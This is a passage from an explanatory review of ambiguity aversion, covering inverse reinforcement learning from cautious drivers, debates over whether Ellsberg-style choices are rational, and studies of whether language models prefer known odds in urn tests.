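| | Avoiding a crash | Keeping up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Car does not brake | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Once the learner has the four products, the row totals give the probabilities and the column totals give the weights. These answers are approximate, because the linear program also allows tables whose entries are not products. For example, the numbers 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same row and column totals as the four products. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the tables that fit the data are close to true products and whether they imply similar weights.

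Even with exact products, a learner may be unable to separate a person's fears from their values. Suppose a crash is possible only if the car ahead brakes, while falling behind is equally bad whether or not that car brakes. A driver who acts on a 0.3 chance of braking, with a weight of 0.8 on avoiding a crash and 0.2 on keeping up, then behaves exactly like one who acts on a 0.6 chance with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. In both cases, the chance of braking times the crash weight is 1.2 times the weight on keeping up. To tell these drivers apart, the learner must see them in situations where a crash can happen in other ways, or where the drivers know the odds.

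### The driving experiment

Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a simulated car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead carried on as before, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Participants knew the four possible manoeuvres and that their own driving did not affect what the car ahead did, but they did not know the probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to train the algorithm and another minute to test it.

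The cutting method does not work well here because a driver prepares for several possible manoeuvres, but an observer sees only her reaction to the one that happens. Singh and colleagues therefore gave each of the four chances an adjustable lower and upper limit, and searched for the limits and cost weights that made her driving most probable under the logit rule. This version tolerates mistakes but loses the cutting method's guarantees.

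For all ten participants, the new model predicted the distance between the cars better than a risk-neutral learner, which assumed that drivers minimised their expected cost under the true chances. The improvement ranged from 2.6% to 22% and averaged about 11%.

The largest improvement was for a highly cautious driver who stayed about six car lengths back on average. The algorithm inferred that this driver treated the chance of braking as anything from about 0.5 to 0.85, when it was 0.3. At one point when the cars were close, the algorithm correctly predicted that the driver would brake, while the risk-neutral learner predicted moves that would have narrowed the gap further. The algorithm did markedly worse than the risk-neutral learner at four points, all when the cars were far apart. For a driver who stayed only about three car lengths back, the algorithm inferred narrow ranges with no bias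 towards any manoeuvre, and the two learners predicted about equally well.

The two learners could also infer different preferences from the same driver's behaviour. For one participant, the risk-neutral learner put a weight of 0.23 on not falling behind, compared with 0.64 in the new model. The risk-neutral learner had attributed some of the driver's caution to a lack of interest in keeping up. The new model predicted this driver's distance 13% better, but nobody knows the driver's true weights, so the experiment cannot confirm that 0.64 is more accurate.

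### Risk, ambiguity or a wrong belief?

The better predictions do not show that the drivers were averse to ambiguity. The risk-neutral learner had to use the true chances, so the new model may have done better only because some drivers had the chances wrong. A driver who firmly believed that the car ahead would brake 70% of the time would also keep well back. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates a person's reward together with her model of how the environment behaves. Such a learner would have been a fairer comparison, though it still could not explain the chooser with the two urns, who acts on a different probability for each colour.

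The drivers could also learn the odds by practice. Each saw about 40 manoeuvres in the training minute, of which about 12 would normally be braking. Yet the cautious driver's inferred range excludes the true chance of 0.3. After that much experience, the driver seems more likely to be giving extra weight to a bad outcome than to be unsure how often it happens. Singh and colleagues accept that their experiment can be read as a test of either risk or ambiguity.

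Their model cannot separate ambiguity aversion from risk aversion, because the same set of probabilities can represent either. Suppose someone knows that the odds are even, but values a bet by its average pay-off in the worst five sevenths of cases, or about 71%. These cases include the 50% in which she loses and about 21% in which she wins, so a bet that pays 100 is worth 30 to her, whichever colour she backs. The learner gives her a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the same as for the chooser with the two urns. As with pessimism, only bets on the known urn would distinguish the two people.

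Researchers could run the same comparison on the road by telling some drivers the exact chances. The inferred range of chances should then shrink to the stated ones if ambiguity explains a driver's caution, but stay wide if risk aversion does.

The model may also exaggerate caution over several steps, because it applies the whole set again at each manoeuvre. Suppose the chooser wins 100 if she draws red from the unknown urn, puts the ball back and then draws black. The urn's contents do not change between draws, so her chance of winning is at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the bet is worth 21 to her under maxmin. The step-by-step rule uses a 0.3 chance of red for the first draw and a 0.3 chance of black for the second, which makes the bet worth only 9.

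### Choosing informative situations

Many observations give the cutting method no new information. Once the chooser has bought red tickets, watching her buy them again rules out no more probabilities, so the learner should offer her black ones. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rui Chen and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. A robot often causes the events that a person responds to, for example by braking in front of her, so it can partly choose what it observes.

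Before each event, the algorithm simulates many possible responses from the person. It calculates the direction each response would cut the set, and favours events whose cuts would differ most from earlier cuts. It can do this without knowing the set, because an action's costs determine the direction of the cut, and the set affects only how much the cut removes.

Rui Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated decision-makers, with 30 runs for each. Predictions improved faster and varied less from run to run than with randomly chosen events. The researchers also recorded a person following a simulated car that the algorithm did not control, then checked whether the algorithm would have favoured the informative manoeuvres. At the most informative point, when the person kept up speed while closing fast on the car ahead, the algorithm would have given that car a 42% chance of accelerating,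 38% of holding its speed and 20% of braking. This preference is mild, and the check does not show that people would reveal more if the algorithm were in control.

The method also assumes that a person's set never changes, although Rui Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt to what they see. This assumption is a particular problem for active learning. If the robot brakes often because braking is informative, the driver will come to expect it, and her set will change while the robot is measuring it.

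### Learning a utility function instead

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, instead assume that the person assigns a single probability to every event, and learn how she values the total reward she ends up with. Suppose she can take a sure €50 or gamble for €150. She may gamble if she has already earned €1,000, but play safe if she has earned nothing. Standard inverse reinforcement learning usually rules this out by assuming that her action depends on her current situation and not on past earnings. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would play a five-step game for money, and 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned.

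The algorithm is given the rewards and searches for a utility function that makes the person's behaviour optimal. Many functions usually fit. Lazzati and Metelli proved that two functions can both explain her behaviour in one environment but lead to completely different choices in another. Observing her in more environments narrows the possibilities, and seeing all her optimal choices in every possible environment would leave only one function.

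This method cannot express ambiguity aversion, because no utility function can explain Ellsberg choices when every event has a single probability. The participants knew all the odds, so their answers could not have revealed the problem.

The approach supplies a curved utility function, which could represent a person's aversion to risk separately from her set of probabilities. The driving model lacks such a function, so it has to represent risk aversion through the set. A learner that combined the two methods could first find the utility function from choices with known odds, and then find the set of probabilities.

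### Allowing for imperfect or cautious people

Some algorithms allow for departures from the best behaviour without modelling their cause. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the analyst set a limit on how far each person might fall short of the best achievable reward. Their algorithm keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. Adding people can only narrow this set. If people's behaviour is varied enough, the algorithm can recover suitable rewards even when nobody comes close to the best behaviour.

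An allowance for mistakes can protect a learner from a false conclusion about values. Suppose the chooser takes a sure 31 over a bet that pays 100 on red, and the learner assumes even odds and a utility of 100 for the prize. With no allowance, the learner wrongly infers that the utility of 31 is at least 50. With an allowance of 20, it infers only that the utility of 31 is at least 30, which is correct. But it still cannot predict that she will prefer the urn with known odds, and the analyst needs to know roughly how ambiguity-averse she is in order to set the allowance.

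Other algorithms model the caution directly. In *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe it with a single number, a distance. They assume that a decision-maker starts from past data and guards against every probability distribution within that distance of it. The algorithm infers the distance from her decisions. For the unknown urn, a best guess of one half and a distance of 0.2 would give the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

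The learner needs little data because it has only one number to find, but it must be given everything else about the decision, including the data she started from. Li and colleagues also assume that her decisions are exactly optimal, and they tested the method on simulated operators of power grids. *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (2016) describes a much more flexible search that covers every convex risk function, including those whose scores don't double when costs double. It starts from a reference function and changes it as little as possible to explain the person's choices.

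*Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) warns that a learning algorithm will infer inaccurate rewards if it doesn't account for people's caution about how the world will respond to their actions. It also shows that calculating cautious behaviour takes only modestly more computation than calculating ordinary behaviour under the logit rule.

### Fitting the models to human data

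No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a maxmin or smooth learner to recover people's values and then tested its predictions on new choices. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (Carney, Hans and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in purpose. The researchers scored 1,583 observations of 29 people who had agreed to attack a simulated computer network. The score rises when someone facing great uncertainty chooses a familiar, safer action over a less familiar one that might achieve more.

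The model gave about 15% of the observations a probability of ambiguity aversion above one half. However, Carney and colleagues set the scoring rules by judgement and did not fit either of the leading models. They compared the scores with those from a model of loss aversion rather than with a separate measure of each person's attitude to unknown odds. An attacker might also choose a familiar tool because it is quicker or she thinks it is more likely to work. The researchers call their work preliminary and say the model still needs calibration.

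Economists have come closer to a proper fit. In the portfolio experiment, Dembo and colleagues found that 83.1% of people scored above 0.8 for consistency with the kinked model, compared with 76.6% for the standard single-prior model. These scores measure how well each model fits past choices and don't test its predictions of new ones. Singh and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti in which maxmin outperformed several other models on single decisions.

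A stronger test would fit a utility function and a set of priors to some of each person's choices, predict the rest, and compare the results with those of a learner that estimates a single prior for each person instead of fixing it in advance. Anyone can reuse the urn decisions that Kratochvíl and colleagues released. A learner could train on the fully known and fully unknown urns, then predict what people stake on the partly known ones. Participants made fewer than 20 decisions each on average, so the learner would probably have to estimate attitudes for groups of similar people. To predict behaviour over longer periods, researchers would also need a rule for how a person's set of priors changes as she sees more draws.

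## Is it rational to be ambiguity-averse?

Most of the dispute about whether ambiguity aversion is rational concerns what a person who considers several priors should do with them when she learns something new. Critics object less to a single choice between two urns than to the choices the same preferences lead to when she can toss a coin, pay for an option or hear evidence before she bets. Both sides accept the test described earlier, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains it to her.

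### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, who felt guilty about his own Ellsberg choices, published the best-known objection in 1961. Suppose a bet on the known urn wins 100 with a chance of 49%, and the chooser with the two urns may instead bet on either colour from the unknown urn. She values the known bet at 49 and each unknown bet at 30, so she takes the known one. Raiffa's alternative is to toss a fair coin, betting on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails:

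1. If the ball is red, she wins if the coin landed heads, which has a chance of one half.
2. If the ball is black, she wins if the coin landed tails, which also has a chance of one half.
3. Her chance of winning is therefore 50% whatever the urn holds, so the coin plan beats the known bet in every state.

If she can flip a coin, she should never pay to swap the unknown urn for the known one. But by her own valuations, she would pay up to 20 to swap a bet on red for a known even chance.

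Her best defence is that the coin's value depends on when she tosses it. If she tosses it before the draw and looks at it, she then holds a bet on red or a bet on black. Either bet is worth 30 to her, so the coin seems to be worth 30 too. If she tosses it after the draw, she has a known even chance of winning whichever ball came out, and that is worth 50. Gilboa and Schmeidler's mixtures are like tossing the coin after the draw, so the preference for hedging in their model does not commit her to valuing a coin tossed before the draw at more than 30. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) goes further, with a model in which people dislike tossing first because it gives them more ambiguous events to think about.

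*Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes one way to make this defence precise, using Sophie Bade's principle that people do not revise their beliefs after an irrelevant signal. The coin landing heads is irrelevant to the urn, so the chooser still thinks the chance of red could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. She therefore still values the bet at 30 and would like to toss again. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) list this inability to commit as one of four reasons why someone might still bet on the known urn. The other three are that she never thinks of the coin, cannot follow the argument or has no fair coin. None of these three would justify her choice once she had a coin and understood the argument.

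She can solve the commitment problem by asking someone else to toss the coin after the draw and place the bet for her. If an experimenter offers this, taking the 49% bet is inconsistent with both the maxmin and smooth models. Kuzmics and colleagues offered it, and 23% of people still took the 49% bet after watching videos about the coin, compared with 58% when the coin was only imaginary.

Raiffa's argument also requires that she can bet on either colour. If only red tickets are for sale, the coin cannot help her, and she can refuse to pay more than 30 for one. Kuzmics proved in 2017 that if someone can randomise and commit, expected utility can explain whatever they choose in any single decision problem. But explaining her choices in different problems may require different priors, as when she refuses to pay 40 for a red ticket one day and for a black ticket the next. This contradiction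 between problems is the one that misleads a learner, and the coin does not remove it.

### The sunk-cost case

Al-Najjar and Weinstein base their main examples on an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A maxmin chooser allows for any number of red balls from 0 to 80. Payoffs are in units of utility, so what follows cannot be explained by her attitude to risk changing as she becomes poorer.

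1. She decides whether to pay 3. If she pays, she receives 10 if the ball is yellow. If she does not, yellow pays nothing.
2. Someone draws a ball and tells her whether it is yellow.
3. If it is not, she bets on black or red, and receives 10 if she is right.

She has four plans, with these payoffs after subtracting the cost:

| Plan | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
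| Do not pay, bet on black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Do not pay, bet on red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, bet on black | 7 | −3 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Pay, bet on red | −3 | 7 | 7 | 3.67 |

The best plan is to pay and then bet on red, because exactly 80 balls are red or yellow. If she does not pay, betting on black is better, because exactly 40 balls are black. These are the usual Ellsberg choices, spread over time.

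Suppose she carries out her plan and the ball is not yellow. She bets on red if she has paid and on black if she has not. But by then the 3 is gone whatever she does, and in both cases she has the same information and a correct bet adds 10. She is letting a sunk cost decide her bet. Economics teachers treat this as an elementary error, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person should be embarrassed to make it.

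She can avoid the error by reconsidering at step 3. A common way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately. If the urn has no red balls, a ball that is not yellow must be black. If it has 80 red balls, the chance of black is 1/3. The chance of black therefore ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of red from 0 to 2/3, so she now prefers black whether or not she has paid. But she has abandoned her plan. She ends up with "pay, bet on black", which she valued at 0.33 at the start, when she could have had 3.33 by keeping her money.

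### Sure losses and unwanted information

A small change turns the broken plan into a certain loss. Suppose the person already holds a ticket that pays 10 if the ball is black or yellow. For a fee of 0.10, she can buy the right to switch from black to red after hearing whether the ball is yellow. She values her ticket at 3.33 and "red or yellow", less the fee, at 6.57, so she pays. If the ball is not yellow, she now prefers black and keeps her original ticket. If it is yellow, she wins 10 with either ticket. Either way, she is 0.10 worse off than if she had done nothing. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, warn that people who abandon their plans can usually be led to a sure loss through a series of trades, each of which they accept willingly.

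Someone who foresees her own change of mind will not buy the right to switch, but she may refuse free information. Suppose she can bet on black or red now, or first hear whether the ball is yellow. Yellow wins 10 whichever color she bets on. If she bets now, she chooses red and holds "red or yellow", worth 6.67. If she hears first, she knows she will choose black and so hold "black or yellow", which she now values at 3.33, so she would pay up to 3.33 not to be told.

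Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially odd because ambiguity is supposed to come from a lack of information, so an ambiguity-averse person should want information more than others do. The amount she would pay to stay ignorant depends on how averse she is. If she considers only chances of red from 2/9 to 4/9, "black or yellow" is worth 5.56 to her, and she would pay at most 1.11. For someone as mildly averse as the typical participant in the Dutch panel, the amount would be even smaller.

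### The defenders' reply

These examples involve two properties of expected utility. Under *dynamic consistency*, a person carries out the plan she judged best at the start. Under *consequentialism*, her choice depends only on what can still happen, not on what she has already paid or might have won. Together they amount to the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg choices violate. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, concludes that a theorist can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three. The maxmin chooser gives up consequentialism if she sticks to her plan and dynamic consistency if she reconsiders it. Siniscalchi thinks she is not confused in either case, so long as she has looked at where her preferences lead and still holds them. But he agrees with the critics that someone who fails to foresee her change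 of mind and takes a sure loss is not rational.

He also denies that the other person dislikes information. Betting now leaves her less informed than listening first, but it also lets her settle on red while she still prefers it. Someone who prefers an even chance of 10 to a sure 2 doesn't necessarily like risk, since the risky option also pays more on average. In the same way, refusing to listen may show only that she wants to commit herself. If she could fix her bets for every possible announcement in advance, information would never hurt her, because she could always ignore it.

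A variant of the example separates these two effects. Suppose without the information she can bet either on "black or yellow" or on red alone. If she first hears whether the ball is yellow, she can bet on yellow when it is and on either red or black when it is not.

| What she can do | Best result she can secure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet without hearing | black or yellow | 3.33 |
| Hear first, with her bets fixed in advance | red or yellow | 6.67 |
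| Hear first, and choose afterwards | black or yellow | 3.33 |

The information is worth 3.33 to her if she can commit, and nothing if she cannot. Siniscalchi gives another example in which information keeps part of its value without commitment.

His answer on sunk costs is that the fee does not affect the bet. Even if the fee were zero, the person who sticks to her plan would still bet on red when yellow would have paid 10 and on black when it would have paid nothing. Her bet depends on the prize she might have won on yellow, because before the draw that prize protected her against having too few red balls. He is right about the mechanism, but her behavior is still odd, because she bets as if she had that protection even after she learns that the ball is not yellow and the protection is gone.

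Ambiguity-averse preferences at a single moment imply nothing about sunk costs without a rule for what the person does later. The critics add dynamic consistency to get the sunk-cost case and updating by Bayes' rule to get the others. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, argues that many of the critics' key arguments do not apply to several newer models. He also thinks Ellsberg's urns are a poor example for showing why reasonable people might want to act cautiously when they do not know the odds.

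Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to single choices. They argue that most real decisions happen in stages, and that economists often use a one-off choice to stand for a longer sequence of decisions they have not modelled. A theory on which the one-off choice is rational should therefore also cover what the person should do when new information arrives. The demand is fair, but it is a stronger objection to a theory that has no answer than to one that has an unattractive answer.

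### Making the priors consistent over time

Hanany and Klibanoff proposed that people stick to their plans by dropping some priors when they learn something. In the sunk-cost case, the person who has paid discards every prior under which fewer than 20 of the 120 balls are red. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, she thinks the chance of red is at least one third, so she has no reason to abandon her bet on red. If she has not paid, she keeps all her priors and thinks the chance of red could be zero. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that she has heard the same announcement in both cases, so facts alone cannot explain the difference in her beliefs.

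Siniscalchi shares this worry. In a version of his example, an urn of 90 balls holds 30 black ones and at most 31 red ones, and the rest are yellow. A person learns that the ball drawn is not yellow and must bet on black or red. If yellow would have won a prize, Hanany and Klibanoff's method leaves her almost certain that the odds are even. If yellow would have won nothing, it leaves her thinking that the chance of red could be anything from zero to one half. Most writers on ambiguity, including Ellsberg, treat it as depending on what a person knows, but here it depends on a prize she can no longer win.

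In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider asked which sets of priors allow a maxmin chooser to update each prior by Bayes' rule and never want to change her plan. The set must be *rectangular*, meaning that it includes every combination of chances from the range she gives to each possible announcement and chances from the range she would hold after each announcement.

For the urn of 120 balls, the chance that the ball is not yellow runs from 1/3 to 1, and after that announcement the chance of black also runs from 1/3 to 1. She knows that exactly a third of the balls are black, but a rectangular set includes chances of black as low as 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, from combining the two lowest figures, and as high as 1, from combining the two highest.

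| Bet that pays 10 | Value with her original priors | Value with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Red | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 0 |

With the larger set, she prefers black to red and also "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", so she no longer makes the Ellsberg choices. Choosing a smaller rectangular set would not restore them. If every combination has to give black a chance of exactly one third, each range must shrink to a single number, which leaves her with only one prior. To be consistent in this example, she therefore has to give up either her knowledge that black's chance is one third or the ambiguity itself.

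How much she has to give up depends on the order in which she learns things. If she is told whether the ball is black, her original set is already rectangular, because the chance of black is known and only the split between red and yellow is ambiguous. Epstein and Schneider's condition suits someone who knows in advance what she will learn and when. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a theory of rational choice should also cover other announcements.

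The smooth model faces stricter limits. Savochkin and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, it can satisfy both properties in only three cases. In the first, there is no ambiguity about which announcement will come. In the second, no ambiguity remains after it comes. In the third, φ has the exponential form used for the smooth chooser in earlier examples, and her beliefs meet a further condition resembling rectangularity.

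### Defending a choice and not being talked out of it

Part of the disagreement comes from using "rational" for two standards. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call a choice *objectively rational* if the person can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. They represent both with the same set of priors. One option is objectively at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. It is subjectively at least as good if maxmin ranks it at least as high.

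The chooser with the two urns can prove to anyone who accepts her priors that a bet on red is better than a sure 25 and worse than a sure 75. For sure amounts between 30 and 70, she can't prove that either option is better, so she has no objectively rational ranking of the two. She still has to choose, and maxmin settles the choice by valuing the bet at 30.

Two axioms connect the standards. *Consistency* requires her to keep any preference she can prove. *Caution* requires her to take a sure option unless she can prove the uncertain one is at least as good. Together with more familiar axioms, they yield the maxmin rule.

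This division also explains why the independence axiom might apply to her in one role and not the other. If she has a proof that one bet is at least as good as another, she can extend it to mixtures of each with a third bet. But she is indifferent between red and black only because she has no reason to favour either. If mixing gives only one of them known odds, as in the earlier example, she can cite that difference as a reason. Gilboa and colleagues think that she need not be embarrassed to prefer the hedge.

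Gilboa and colleagues concede that Caution is much more demanding than Consistency, and that maxmin is extreme if the set contains every prior the hard evidence allows. Without Caution, a person could use a smaller set for her actual choices, or pick one prior and maximise expected utility. She could also value the bet on red at its highest expected utility, 70, without contradicting anything she can prove. The argument therefore makes ambiguity aversion permissible but not obligatory. Critics can still try to change her mind, because Gilboa and colleagues treat which arguments persuade people as an empirical question. If critics use the sunk-cost case to talk her out of her preferences and succeed, those preferences were not subjectively rational for her.

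### Valuing the chances themselves

The philosopher Richard Bradley offers a different defence of ambiguity aversion. In standard theory, the value of a chance at a prize is proportional to its probability, so moving from no chance to an even chance is worth as much as moving from an even chance to certainty. Bradley sees no reason why everyone must value chances this way. A person may care about having a chance, and each further increase in that chance may matter less to her than the one before.

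Suppose someone values a chance *p* of winning at √*p* times the value of winning, and thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. A known 50% chance is worth √0.5 = 0.707 to her. A bet on either colour from the unknown urn is worth the average of √0.3 and √0.7, which is 0.692. She therefore prefers the known urn whichever colour she bets on, and values a bet on the unknown urn the same as a known chance of about 48%, close to the figure for the median Dutch participant.

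She maximises expected utility, treating chances of winning as the prizes. In Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, adding a win on yellow raises her chance of winning by two thirds if 60 balls are yellow, but not at all if none are. Because the addition differs between states, her choices no longer violate the sure-thing principle. The formula is the same as in the smooth model, but the concave curve now describes something she wants, so an observer who treated it as a bias and removed it would discard one of her values.

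This view makes the learner's task harder. Suppose her utility for sure amounts of money is also a square root. She is then indifferent between a sure 50 and a known 50% chance of 100, and her choices with known odds look like those of someone with linear utility. A learner that measured her utility from those choices, as proposed earlier, would detect neither curve.

Valuing chances may not make ambiguity aversion rational. A patient might understandably value a fair chance of getting a scarce medicine, but it is harder to see why someone who has just won 100 should care how likely she was to win. Theorists can also make any choice look consistent if they may add anything they like to the description of an outcome. And valuing chances does not prevent changes of mind. Suppose a chooser who values chances thinks it equally likely that none or 80 of the 120 balls in the urn are red. At the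 start she values "red or yellow" at 0.816 and "black or yellow" at 0.789. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, she values black at 0.683 and red at 0.612, so she switches from red to black, just as the maxmin chooser does. She would keep her plan only if she still cared about the chances she had at the start, and the critics would ask why those chances should matter to her now.

### Where the two sides part

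Everyone in this debate accepts the calculations. Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that a rational person does not end up with an option that is worse in every state, and that Ellsberg choices cannot fully satisfy both consistency properties. They disagree about whether a person may reasonably commit in advance to choices that go against her later judgement of the odds.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker can reasonably throw away his cigarettes, because he cannot reason his craving away. They argue that a set of priors is different, because the person made it herself to help her think and can replace it if it serves her badly. Siniscalchi answers that only her preferences matter, whatever model she used to form them. If she has examined her later preference for black and still has it, it is as much a fact about her as a craving is, and he sees no objective way to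 call only one of these urges legitimate.

This dispute rests on a disagreement about what beliefs are. The critics hold that only facts should change a belief, so a set of priors does not count as one if updating it on facts alone can lead someone to abandon her earlier plans. They add that if probabilities exist only in people's minds, there is no true probability to be unsure of, and caution makes sense only when someone else knows more. That argument is weak for an urn, which holds a definite number of red balls, and stronger for an election. Nehring (2016) suspects that the critics doubt the notion of ambiguity itself as well as the models of ambiguity aversion. These doubts are separate, since someone can reject maxmin and still think that her evidence does not support a single probability.

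The critics' case is strongest when a person learns in stages and cannot commit to a plan, or when she pays for known odds even though someone will toss Raiffa's coin for her. They have not shown that she makes a mistake in a single choice with no coin on offer. Maximizing expected utility would prevent conflicts between her plans and her later choices, but only if she settles on one prior. When the evidence allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.7, she can defend choosing 0.5 no better than she can defend her caution. How much the conflicts harm her also depends on who carries out her plans, since a delegate that keeps to the bet she chose at the start can let her hear the news without changing the bet.

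## Are language models themselves ambiguity-averse?

A language model that chooses on someone's behalf has its own way of handling unknown odds, which can affect its choices even if it has learned the person's preferences correctly. In published urn tests, most models choose the urn with known odds almost every time. These tests do not show how strong the preference is, or whether the models are only repeating the usual answer to a famous puzzle. They cover only models released between 2023 and 2025, and no published study appears to have tested the models of late 2026.

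### What the models choose

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put Ellsberg's two-urn question to models from four companies. Each model chose an urn for a $20 bet on red and then for a $20 bet on black. The researchers used four large models as their benchmark (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B), and each answered 100 times. All four chose the known urn for both colours every time.

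*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested the smaller models Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. The known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the unknown urn held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Only a red ball won, and the prize varied. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, which the paper describes as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show. In human experiments, a median of 59% of subjects are ambiguity-averse, according to a review of 39 studies cited in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017).

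The comparison is misleading because the human figure counts people while the model figure counts repeated answers from one model. A person with a slight but steady preference for known odds would also give the same answer 100 times.

One version of Olmo3-7B, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length before answering, at first seemed neutral toward ambiguity. Tak and colleagues then found that it was mostly choosing based on the order of the options. They had randomised that order, so a model that always picks the first option would take the known urn about half the time, as a neutral model might.

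Qwen3-4B resembled the chooser with the two urns when its reasoning mode was on. Its utility was close to linear in money, it weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities, and it showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. Someone who had tested it only on known odds would have expected it to be indifferent between the urns.

### How strong is the preference?

If a model thinks red and black are equally likely, both urns have the same expected utility, so an expected-utility maximiser may pick either. Bini and colleagues' prompt offered no "indifferent" option. A model that broke ties at random would take the known urn for both colours in about 25 of 100 runs, so the results rule out random choice. But they are consistent with an expected-utility maximiser that always breaks ties in favour of known odds, since doing so doesn't lower its expected utility.

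Only red won in Tak and colleagues' experiment, so their results could also arise if the models assigned red a lower probability in the unknown urn. A model that maximised expected utility but gave red a 49% chance there would take the known urn every time. To rule this out, Tak and colleagues would have had to offer the same bet on black.

A near-perfect score is also weak evidence of how much a model would give up for known odds. Qwen3-4B switched sharply from a sure amount to a gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher, which implies a large β in the logit rule. Suppose β is 4 and the prize is 100. A model that values the unknown bet at 49 and the known bet at 50 then chooses the known bet 98% of the time. A model that values the unknown bet at 30, like the chooser with the two urns, almost always chooses the known bet. The two models score nearly the same on this test, but the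 first would give up 1 for known odds and the second would give up 20.

The preference can also change with context. Studies have found that sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act sad, it chose the known urn more often. When they instead added a pattern representing sadness to the model's internal activity, it chose the known urn less often. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically, and its answers depended on whether its reasoning mode was on. Results from a single neutral prompt are therefore weak evidence of a lasting attitude.

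### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues tried to correct the models' answers by adding one sentence that told the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. The share of answers they classed as rational rose by about 4 percentage points across twelve models and six preference questions, including the urn question. They pooled the six questions, so this figure does not show the effect on the urn answers.

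The urn question is also a poor test of such a correction, because a model that followed the instruction perfectly and assumed even odds would be indifferent between the urns. It could keep choosing the known urn both times, and Bini and colleagues would still count its answers as irrational.

They also tried two longer instructions, but only on three questions with known odds. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of well-known human biases, with a warning to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points compared with the single sentence. The four-step procedure would be incomplete for the unknown urn because it requires weighting each outcome by its probability, which the question does not give.

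### How closely do models follow expected utility?

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely models' choices follow expected utility. Its measure plays the same role as β in the logit rule. Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 urn gambles that paid between $0 and $3, some with known odds and some with partly or largely unknown odds. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is.

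GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5, and Helzner puts the probability of a real downward trend at 98%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates varied between 53 and 85 with no clear trend. The same contrast appeared when the models chose which insurance claims to investigate. Helzner calculated that the insurance test would probably have missed a decline in Claude's sensitivity as large as GPT-4o's, so he leaves open whether temperature affects Claude.

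Although the gambles resemble Ellsberg's, Helzner says the study shows nothing about ambiguity aversion. His statistical model is an unusually flexible expected-utility learner. It infers the odds of each gamble from the language model's description, and the descriptions barely limit how those odds can differ between gambles. Suppose two of the gambles were bets on red and on black from the same unknown urn. The learner could give each a 0.3 chance of winning, although the two chances should add up to 1. The chooser with the two urns would then score highly for following expected utility. If the learner could not fit her choices, it would treat them as noise and give her a low score. Helzner suggests adding an explicit measure of ambiguity attitude and analysing the gambles separately by how ambiguous they are.

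### Does alignment training make models more cautious?

Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and this training can change how they handle risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) measured the risk attitudes of 50 models with five tasks. In one, a model has $10 and can invest any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the investment and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times that amount. Each dollar invested gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model would invest everything. Some models always did, while others invested little or nothing.

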